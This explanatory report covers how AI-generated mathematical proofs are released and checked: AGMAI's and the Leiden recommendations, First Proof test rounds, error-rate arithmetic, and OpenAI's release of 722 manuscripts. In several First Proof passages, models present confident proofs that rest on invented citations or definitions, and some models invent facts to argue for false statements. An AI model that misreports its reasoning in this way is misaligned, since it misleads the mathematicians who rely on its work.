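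In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but the text disappointed him. The text dwells on routine setup, then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He thought he could perhaps check the calculations in an afternoon, but that wouldn't tell him why anyone would try this approach or what else it could prove. Questioning ChatGPT for an hour didn't help much.

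Yuen had received a draft a couple of days earlier but had been too busy to read it, so someone had at least tried to consult an expert. He wished that OpenAI had spent "a couple more prompts" on the writing. That would have taken little work compared with finding the proof, and it might have saved time for every specialist who opened the paper.

OpenAI also released an account of how the model had found each proof. A second model wrote it from the original working notes and the finished papers, so it is a reconstruction. Parts of it are useful, such as the sphere-packing chapter's description of an early approach that could never have reached the right answer because it measured the overall size of a function without tracking where the function was negative. Yuen found the account of his own problem "interesting but opaque". Readers cannot tell how much the second model tidied the account,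 which is one reason to publish the prompts as well.

### Why the number of failures matters

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A company that announces ten solutions may have tried its model on 12 problems, a success rate of 83%, or on 1,000, a success rate of 1%.

The number of failures also affects how far readers should trust a proof that nobody has checked. Suppose a model produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the problems it cannot solve. If it tries 20 problems and solves ten, the other ten yield 0.2 wrong proofs on average, so about 98% of its proofs are correct. If it tries 1,000 and solves ten, the other 990 yield about 20 wrong proofs, so only about a third of its proofs are correct. A reader who sees only the finished proofs cannot tell these cases apart. Formal proofs avoid this problem because Lean would reject the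 wrong ones.

Leaving out failed attempts also makes solutions look cheaper than they were. OpenAI estimated that the computing to find its ten August solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. If it had tried 100 problems in all, at the same average cost, the ten solutions would have cost $20,000.

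Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test in which the number of problems attempted is known. Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance, and five AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a limit of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. If GPT-6 Astra had spent the full limit on every problem, each solution would have cost about $10,000. The test may understate the models' ability, since a model can find a correct argument and fail to formalize it. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems and resolved nine (2.5%). These nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

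A failure count is hard to interpret without knowing how the company chose its problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares OpenAI's October results with the 45% success rate from an earlier announcement. The October results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only those OpenAI considers fully solved. The October list may have contained harder problems, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that the model became worse.

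### How AGMAI came about

OpenAI responded to the Fields medalists' declaration of September 2026 by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. It is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of results that the company had announced without details.

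Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, explains that the members are unpaid, nobody else joins their discussions, and they have signed nothing restricting their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The institute provides legal and technical support. These are good safeguards, but the separation is not complete, because Gowers had disclosed access to OpenAI's models.

Hairer thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor scholarship if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better. He expected the companies to use the group's statements for publicity, and he acknowledged that nine people could not represent the whole profession. In a comment on his post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the problem was a lack of advice. He wrote that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested.

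AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, which is a weaker claim than a majority. Because the respondents chose to fill in a public form, their replies are better evidence of what concerned mathematicians want than of what mathematicians in general think.

### AGMAI's recommendations

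AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on September 29. It opens with a request that AI companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The rest is advice for companies that continue. Capucci (2026) approved of putting the request before the advice.

The advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual customs by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Anthropic's arrangement with Alman and Vassilevska Williams is close to this. For results that nobody yet understands, AGMAI gives companies five technical steps:

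1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
2. Deposit the results promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes. Do not use the release to market a model.
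3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its working notes, the time taken and the estimated cost of computing.
4. Formalize the proof as far as possible, and include a challenge file so that others can check it with Comparator. If this would cause an unacceptable delay, state how much of the proof is formal.
5. Explain how the AI came to work on each problem. For a large batch, also explain how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

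Under the first step, OpenAI should have cited Cohn and Miller whether or not its model had learned the idea from them, and this obligation does not depend on proving a motive. AGMAI accepts that current models may not attribute or explain ideas as well as a good mathematician does, but it still expects a company to get the best it can out of them. OpenAI's August release did well on formal proofs but gave no count of failures. The company said its October release drew on AGMAI's advice, although Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs in that release.

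AGMAI also wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding their proofs, on the grounds that a company that releases an unexplained proof leaves other people with months of work. The amount would depend on how important and complex the results are. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide how to spend the money, so that a company could not steer research toward whatever made its model look best. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as examples.

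The group also wants mathematicians to have fair access to powerful models. Capucci understood the group to believe that this would help mathematics more than the companies' own problem-solving would. In August OpenAI described a program giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. But the ten results came from an internal model, so the program did not give mathematicians the same access as the company had.

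### The Leiden Declaration

Three months before AGMAI's advice, a different group had based its *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on the duties of human authors. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden in September 2025, and some of them spent the next eight months drafting the declaration. Jim Portegies, who led the project, complained that technology companies often kept important details private. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose methods appeared in a journal more than a year after the company announced its results on competition problems.

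Under the declaration, human authors keep sole responsibility for a proof's correctness and the completeness of its citations. They should disclose the tools and computing they used, actively look for the sources of the model's ideas, and say so when they cannot trace them. Professional societies might also require a human description of the central argument, formal verification or an outside review before submission. OpenAI accepted responsibility for correctness in August, which is only part of an author's responsibilities under the declaration.

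OpenAI disagreed with the declaration's signers about authorship. Alper and colleagues want credit and responsibility to stay with people. OpenAI argued that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. Separating credit from responsibility makes the disagreement easier to resolve. A company could credit the model with finding the argument and still name a mathematician who takes responsibility for the proof and its references.

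AGMAI and the Leiden group also differ on speed. AGMAI wants significant results released as soon as possible, while Alper and colleagues ask individual mathematicians to consider whether keeping to their values is worth a delay. They were partly addressing different situations. A mathematician choosing a tool can wait, but if a company withholds a solution it already has, other people keep working on a problem that has already been solved.

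In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He would rather mathematicians develop new forms of recognition and new ways to evaluate machine-produced results. This is a reasonable criticism of allowing only human authors, but it is weaker against the rules on citation and disclosure, since Bachman also wants new expectations for attribution.

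### Reporting reasoning and computation separately

Some proofs combine an argument with a large calculation, and a company may have checked one much better than the other. Suppose someone wants to show that a function is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. They argue that its slope is never steeper than 2, so it is enough to check that the function exceeds 0.001 at 1,001 evenly spaced points. Every number in the interval is within 0.0005 of one of these points, and the function can fall by at most 0.001 over that distance. A computer then confirms that the function exceeds 0.001 at all 1,001 points. If the claim about the slope is wrong, the function could dip below zero between two points, and the theorem would be unproved even though every calculation was right.

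For this reason Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose that authors in information theory, the mathematics of communication, report the two kinds of checking on separate scales:

| Level | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked it completely | The proof does not depend on a computation |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked it | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as a simulation |
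| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as an exact calculation |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone reproduced the certificate independently, or a proof assistant checked it |

A proof is only as reliable as its weakest necessary part. Tian and Narayanan give the example of a result on the binary deletion channel, a model of a connection that loses some of the bits sent through it without marking where. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to calculate how much information the channel can carry, to within a hundredth of a bit. The calculations have rigorous certificates, but the agents audited one another's reasoning, and Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning and regard the result as provisional.

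They also do not count an author's acceptance of responsibility as evidence that the author checked the proof. Several of the papers they examined contain only an acceptance of responsibility. In two papers on another communication problem, by contrast, the author states that he independently verified every statement and proof. Readers learn much more from such a statement, which takes a minute to write, than from a general promise to stand by the work.

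### Speed, competition and enforcement

These duties can delay useful results and hold up research that builds on them. OpenAI's August announcement lists five papers that built on its unit distance disproof in little more than two months. But mathematicians had reviewed that disproof, as Tokenfeed's *An AI disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* noted, and the follow-up papers still came quickly. Most of the duties are also quick for a company with a strong model, which can search for earlier work, improve the text and publish its prompts within days. People take much longer to understand a proof, but AGMAI asks companies to fund that work after the release.

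Competition is a harder problem, because a laboratory that spends two weeks tracing sources may lose credit for a theorem to a rival that posts immediately. The careful laboratory could partly protect itself by depositing a dated version with its verification status and improving it afterward. This would not help with AGMAI's opening request, because a company that stopped testing advanced problems would leave them to its competitors. Writing about research generally, Alfes and colleagues warn that blanket bans could push AI use into "opaque settings".

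In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives their recommendation, which was to form lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, rather than request a stop. Partnerships are more likely to happen, although the companies would have much more money and computing power than their partners.

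Nothing obliges a company to perform any of these duties. AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company, Hairer wrote that the laboratories could ignore it, and Alper and colleagues acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. The day after OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of "total disregard" for scientific norms because it had ignored the request to stop. OpenAI had ignored that request, but AGMAI wrote most of its advice for companies that would do so, and a company that follows some of the advice is not disregarding the group entirely.

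Public criticism led OpenAI staff to withdraw the Erdős claim and the company to reword its August announcement, though in both cases the original claim had already spread. Mathematicians can also set conditions before they help. Alper and colleagues ask them to enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, and an expert could insist on proper citations and a count of failures before agreeing to review a proof. Such conditions give mathematicians some influence over a company that wants their endorsement, but very little over one that is satisfied with a Lean proof.

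## How often unchecked AI proofs are wrong

How much checking a laboratory owes its readers depends partly on how often its models' proofs are wrong. Nobody has measured this for the proofs that companies release, because experts have read only a small share of them. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first four days after OpenAI's October release, but specialists are unlikely to have read many of the 722 manuscripts by then. The best evidence comes from First Proof, a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems questions from unpublished research.

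### The first round of First Proof

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions for anyone to try and kept their own answers encrypted for about a week. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results needed for larger theorems, and each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The organizers did not formally grade the attempts, so there is no full count of how many proofs people submitted or how many were wrong.

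The organizers had also tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt per question. According to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026), the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch of a proof for the first was also online, but the models could not fill its gaps.

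OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. On February 14 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five, because the company now believed its proof for the second question was wrong. OpenAI had misjudged one of the six, even with feedback from experts. Its staff had also suggested strategies to the model, asked it to expand some steps and, for some questions, picked the best of several attempts, so the results do not show what the model could do alone.

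Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared to solve six First Proof problems, though experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The organizers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet and designed the next round to include referees, according to the Harvard mathematics department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

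### Two rounds with referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems between May 28 and June 1, 2026. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. About 30 specialists reviewed the anonymized answers, with two or three referees per answer. The editors used their reports to rate each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An answer with a mathematical gap could still be rated as needing minor revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could repair the gap without a second review. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct answer's rating below minor revisions.

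The systems produced 39 answers. The editors rated five as flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, so 17 (44%) passed. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that no single system passed on all seven. The best one passed on six.

The organizers ran a third round from October 2 to 5, 2026, on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Wrong answers now lost points, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong proof. First Proof (2026) announced the highest and lowest scores, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the rest. Most systems in both rounds were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, attempt and check a proof.

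| Test | System | Main model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 10 (no answer to one) |
| May–June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| May–June 2026 | Single query | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| May–June 2026 | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| October 2026 | Single query | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
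| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 10 |
| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 (declined five) |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

Technical faults affected two of the June results. ProofCouncil lost one problem to repeated server timeouts, and *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves that problem out of its analysis. The Momus team reported that similar faults had corrupted parts of its run.

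A system can lower its error rate by declining to answer. Siege solved only three of ten problems, but three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. A company that releases only the proofs it trusts should likewise have a lower error rate than its model does across all the problems it tries.

Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. A system that was right only 60% of the time would still solve at least nine of the ten problems in about one test in twenty. The problems and the scoring also changed between rounds, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the results. The increase from five to seven for OpenAI's models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

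The problems also differed from typical open questions because all of them had fairly short proofs that people had already found. For the second round, the organizers tested candidate problems on several public models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten chosen. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system solved eight of ten problems in each of the first two rounds, with human experts grading the proofs. Because the organizers have published their answers to both sets, such scores are weaker evidence than results from a closed test.

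In at least four of the 22 failing answers from the second round, the model acknowledged that its proof was incomplete. In others, it claimed a complete proof, but a citation concealed the problem. Larry Guth of MIT had set a problem about how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch areas. GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the required theorem in a few lines from a proposition it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The proposition was essentially the theorem it had to prove, and it does not appear in the paper.

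Another citation error was harder to notice. On a problem about a randomly changing system, GPT-5.5 Pro's proof required a property to hold for every starting state. The model cited a result that guarantees the property only for almost every state, which allows exceptions with probability zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors said that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint this error.

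The referees repeatedly found that the answers explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Henry Yuen made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof on quantum games, though the proof was correct. Readers therefore cannot take a rushed crucial step as a sign that a proof is wrong, but they can use it to decide where to look first.

### How well models find errors

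A company with hundreds of proofs and few people willing to read them will probably ask models to do much of the checking. Models are sometimes too ready to accept what they are asked to prove. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded models' answers to university-level problems, a few of which asked for a proof of a false statement. One such statement concerned minimum spanning trees, the shortest ways of connecting all the points in a network. Several models invented facts to argue for the false part. GPT-5 Pro recognized that the statement was false but offered a proof of a different false claim. These models date from 2025, so their successors may do better.

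More recent models can find well-hidden errors, but not every time. Aletheia's output for the seventh question of the first round included two proofs, one valid and one with a hidden error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes ten separate attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to check the invalid proof. The agent marked the faulty step as flawed or unresolved nine times and accepted it once without examining it carefully. A company that ran the check only once might have passed the proof. We can't infer much from these attempts about how often the agent would miss other errors, because they all tested the same known error.

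*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a broader test from the referee reports of First Proof's second round, which record what each error was and where it occurred. The test leaves out one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and it keeps only answers on which the referees agreed. Requiring agreement makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the proofs that were hardest for experts to judge, so a model could score well on the test and still do poorly on those proofs.

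### What a second check adds

If a model is right 90% of the time, 900 of every 1,000 proofs are correct and 100 are wrong. A check that passes every correct proof but catches only 80% of the wrong ones lets 20 wrong proofs through, so 900 of the 920 proofs that pass are correct, or about 97.8%. A second, independent check of the same quality misses four of those 20, which raises the share to 900 of 904, or about 99.6%.

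At these rates, about nine of 400 proofs that had passed one check would be wrong, and readers could not tell which nine. Two independent checks would reduce the number to about two. The risk of error also grows when people build on the results. If a new paper uses five theorems, each with a 97.8% chance of being correct, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are correct is about 90%.

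The reliability of a proof that passes depends as much on how often the model is right as on the check. If the model were right half the time, as GPT-5.5 Pro was in the second round of First Proof, 500 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones would pass the first check, so only 83% of the proofs that passed would be right.

A second check adds less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that 15 of the 100 wrong proofs contain errors that neither check can detect, perhaps because both use the same model. If each check still catches 80 of the 100, the first misses those 15 and five others. The second catches nearly all of the five but none of the 15, so about 15 wrong proofs pass both checks. The probability that a proof that passes is correct rises only from 97.8% after one check to 98.3% after both.

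In the second round of First Proof, two AI attempts probably shared a blind spot on a problem about the chance that a weighted sum of biased coin tosses reaches its average. One came from a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro and the other from the UCLA harness, which uses the same model. Both attempted to reduce the problem to one with equal weights, using similar lemmas that the referees could not find in the cited publications. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas in the UCLA proof.

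These two systems also produced passing proofs for the same five problems, although the UCLA run cost $4,799 and the single query $117. ProofCouncil produced passing proofs for the coin problem and one other that the first two systems had both failed. It was a different program and made some use of models from Google and Anthropic, so either difference may have helped. A company that wants independent checks would do better to combine different models with human readers than to run one model many times.

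### How often people's papers are wrong

People's proofs are sometimes wrong too, but the available counts do not allow a direct comparison with AI-generated proofs. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports about 2,600 withdrawn papers in arXiv's mathematics categories. The study was looking for results that someone else had already proved, and found 33 candidates from the wording of the withdrawal notices. It does not report how many of the others were withdrawn because of errors.

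The WithdrarXiv dataset of 2024 sorts withdrawn papers by reason, but it covers all fields, not only mathematics. It includes papers withdrawn by September 2024, according to *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025). The largest category, with 6,018 papers, is factual, methodological or other critical errors, including failed proofs. Those papers are about 0.3% of the two million that arXiv held in the early 2020s. Many authors wrote only that their paper contained "some mistakes".

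The true share of papers with serious errors must be higher than the share withdrawn, because a withdrawal requires someone to find the error and the author to accept it. Many preprints have few careful readers, and Shinichi Mochizuki never agreed that his proof contained an error. An author who can repair the proof normally posts a corrected version instead of withdrawing the paper, and one who can't may leave it online. Withdrawals also take years to accumulate, so a low count soon after an AI release is little evidence of a low error rate.

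There is no reliable error rate for refereed papers either. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, by Tanswell and Berg (2025), cites several studies that found referees often do not check whether a proof is correct, or do not check thoroughly. Tanswell and Berg also point to the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians who worked on that proof expect it to contain many errors, but believe experts could fix all of them without substantial new mathematics. Retractions give little more information. *zbMATH Open* (2021), a paper about a large database of mathematical literature, lists the common reasons for retraction as a question that still needed research.

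A fair comparison would also have to use work at the same stage. Mathematicians normally check their own work before posting a preprint, while First Proof's referees graded whatever the systems produced. The nearest human equivalent would be a first draft, and nobody records how many first drafts are wrong. The 0.3% withdrawal rate and the 56% of answers that failed in First Proof's second round therefore don't show that models are nearly 200 times less reliable than people.

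### Whether a good record can replace checking

It would take a great deal of checking to establish that a model's proofs are almost always correct, which a company might give as a reason for mathematicians to accept the next one without reading it. Suppose experts examine 100 of the model's proofs, chosen at random, and find no errors. A model with an error rate of 3% would do this well about 5% of the time, so even after a perfect record, 12 of the next 400 proofs could be wrong. The record also predicts later results less well when the company changes the model or tries harder problems.

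Tanswell and Berg argue that a model's record, however good, cannot provide the kind of justification mathematicians expect from a proof, though they accept that a reliable model could give strong evidence that a theorem is true. They compare such evidence with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a large number is prime. A number that is not prime has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. Relying on the test may well be safer than trusting a long human proof, but mathematicians do not count passing it as a proof that the number is prime.

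The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed an explanation in 2009. He argued that a proof must be transferable, meaning that its steps alone can convince an expert of the conclusion. The record of a Miller–Rabin test does not meet this condition, because the expert also has to trust that the person who ran it chose the numbers at random rather than picking ones that would give the desired answer. A model's good track record also fails this condition, because it is a fact about where the proof came from and not one of its steps.

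Easwaran's condition is hard to apply to some accepted theorems, such as the four-color theorem, whose computer proof has too many cases for any expert to consider each one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that traditional proofs also depend on trusting that people calculated correctly. The condition therefore describes what mathematicians want from a written proof better than what they will accept as established. It applies regardless of who wrote the proof, so an AI-generated proof is transferable if an expert can follow it and is convinced by its steps.

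Tanswell and Berg give another argument against relying on past success, using a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A model learns from a finite number of examples, and any such set fits more than one rule. Kripke imagined an operation called "quus" that agrees with addition until the total passes a number nobody has reached, so every sum people have calculated fits both operations. Similarly, a model might have learned a pattern in which 2 + 2 is 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, and its earlier answers would not reveal this.

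People also learn from a finite number of examples, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows differences in what they learn to be rare and easily corrected. Models already fail in strange and unpredictable ways. This reply would be much weaker if models' mistakes became as rare and ordinary as people's, but the danger is real at present. In First Proof's second round, Momus based one answer on an invented definition of the problem's central concept. The referees discovered this by reading the answer, so the case supports checking proofs but gives no reason to distrust those that have passed a careful reading.

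Tanswell and Berg doubt that careful reading is a realistic solution for long proofs. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person checks it for mistakes. Experts tend to trust a colleague with the routine parts of a proof, but a model can make errors there that no competent mathematician would make, so the reader has to stay alert throughout. Tanswell and Berg expect staying alert to become harder as models improve, because people are bad at watching for rare errors.

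First Proof does not test this prediction, because its second-round referees read answers of at most 12 pages, and more than half of those answers failed. Referees might be less alert if they had to read 400 longer papers of which only nine were wrong. This is a good reason to expect human checking to miss errors in a large release, but it does not imply that a theorem is less well justified once a specialist has worked through its proof and understood it.

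They are also skeptical of having a model translate its proof into a formal one, because the translation might make the theorem trivial or add an assumption, and they think checking the formal proof by hand could be as hard as reading the original. But the reader needs to confirm only the statement, its definitions and the axioms, because Lean's kernel checks the rest. Once the reader has confirmed these, the model's earlier success rate no longer matters. Their objection still applies to the written proof, which can differ from the formal one, as it does in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

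## Releasing hundreds of proofs at once and the cost of checking them

First Proof's referees had 39 short answers to read in the second round. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts at once, most without a formal proof of the main result. Somebody has to check those papers before others can rely on them, and mathematicians disagree about whether a company may leave that work to outsiders.

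### What OpenAI released

The proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from September 21, states that the model's training began on August 28 and that it had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The company sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, one for each problem it considered solved or substantially advanced. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI called 63% of these problems fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27%. Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), whereas roughly 10,000 copies of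 a model had worked on Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI put the papers in a GitHub repository, along with Lean code for many of them, estimates of the computing used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI warns in the repository's introduction that results without formal proofs may contain errors.

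One of the most admired papers concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin part of it. The new result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. For x = 10⁸⁰, that bound is about 10⁷⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10⁴⁰. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

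Another paper is about whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. A reader therefore has to check three papers before trusting the answer.

### How many results have formal proofs

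OpenAI said in early October that it had formalized 300 top-line results out of the 719 manuscripts that remained after it withdrew three, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, put the share at around 45% of the original 722, or about 325 papers.

The two figures do not show that the share rose by three percentage points, because the November count includes every paper with some Lean code, even if the code covers only a minor result. Xena also finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of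 the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. Xena had the impression that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on October 8 that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. That count may use a stricter test, but it is much lower than OpenAI's 300 and hard to reconcile with it.

Even when a formal proof is complete, someone has to check that its statement matches the paper's. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to the Xena post, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on many of the papers, though the post gave no reason to expect failures.

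### What readers had confirmed and revised

The theorem about the zeta function is among the best supported in the release. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which human experts have reviewed. Someone outside the company repeated the Lean check, and a follow-up preprint had appeared by October 10. In November, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave a stronger result about the zeta function, although OpenAI's paper also covers the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions.

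OpenAI revised more than a dozen manuscripts in the first two days. Leech and colleagues considered repairs normal for research at this level. OpenAI publishes a list of its changes, so readers can at least see which papers it has altered. But the published counts cover only Lean code, repairs and withdrawals, not manuscripts that a specialist has read in full and accepted.

Asking a public model is a poor substitute for such a reader. Melissa Lee, who wrote the Information Age article on the release, asked ChatGPT about the results, and its output described at least one prominent proof as "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't identify a specific error, so this is weak evidence against the proof. It does illustrate an imbalance, because outside readers had no access to the unreleased model that OpenAI could use to check the papers.

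### How the release compares with AGMAI's recommendations

OpenAI said it had drawn on *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which AGMAI had published a week earlier. The company followed parts of the advice.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Tested about 4,000 and defended further testing | Not met |
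| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published about two weeks after saying it had solved more than 100 problems | Met |
| Find and cite the sources of ideas | Cited some earlier work, but critics found the attribution poor | Partly met |
| Write readable papers | Published papers of very uneven quality | Partly met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations | Not met |
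| Name the model and publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Left the model unnamed, gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimated computing | Partly met |
| Formalize as far as possible and state the status | Formalized fewer than half and promised more | Partly met |
| Explain the choice of problems and count the failures | Gave the total number attempted | Partly met |
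| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs | Promised |

OpenAI said it was still looking at repositories run by mathematicians that would meet the guidelines, effectively admitting that GitHub did not. It promised better citations and explanations in future releases. AGMAI had asked companies to do that work before a release.

The missing prompts are the hardest omission to excuse. If almost every result took only one prompt, publishing the missing ones would have meant copying a few hundred pieces of text. Formalizing the remaining proofs would have taken much more effort, and AGMAI's advice allows for that.

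OpenAI disclosed a total of 4,000, which gives an overall failure rate, but some critics overlooked it. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems' subjects, made a similar complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The total is more information than OpenAI gave with its August results, but it does not separate hard problems from easy ones. Wilton also objected that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems, and that objection still stands.

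AGMAI also asked companies not to turn a release into marketing. OpenAI announced the results on its website and on X, where the post had more than 15 million views within a day. Some publicity was unavoidable for results like these, but it is less clear whether OpenAI needed to release them all on one day. Doing so brought much of the attention and also created the burden of checking.

### What checking would cost

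OpenAI can produce a proof by running a program, but a mathematician has to set aside other work to check one. Subtracting the 300 formalized results from the 719 manuscripts leaves 419 to read in full. If a specialist needs 20 hours for each, checking them all would take 8,380 hours, or about five years of work at 1,700 hours a year.

Twenty hours is an assumption, and the answer changes in direct proportion to it:

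| Hours per manuscript | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,095 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 8,380 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 20,950 | 12.3 |
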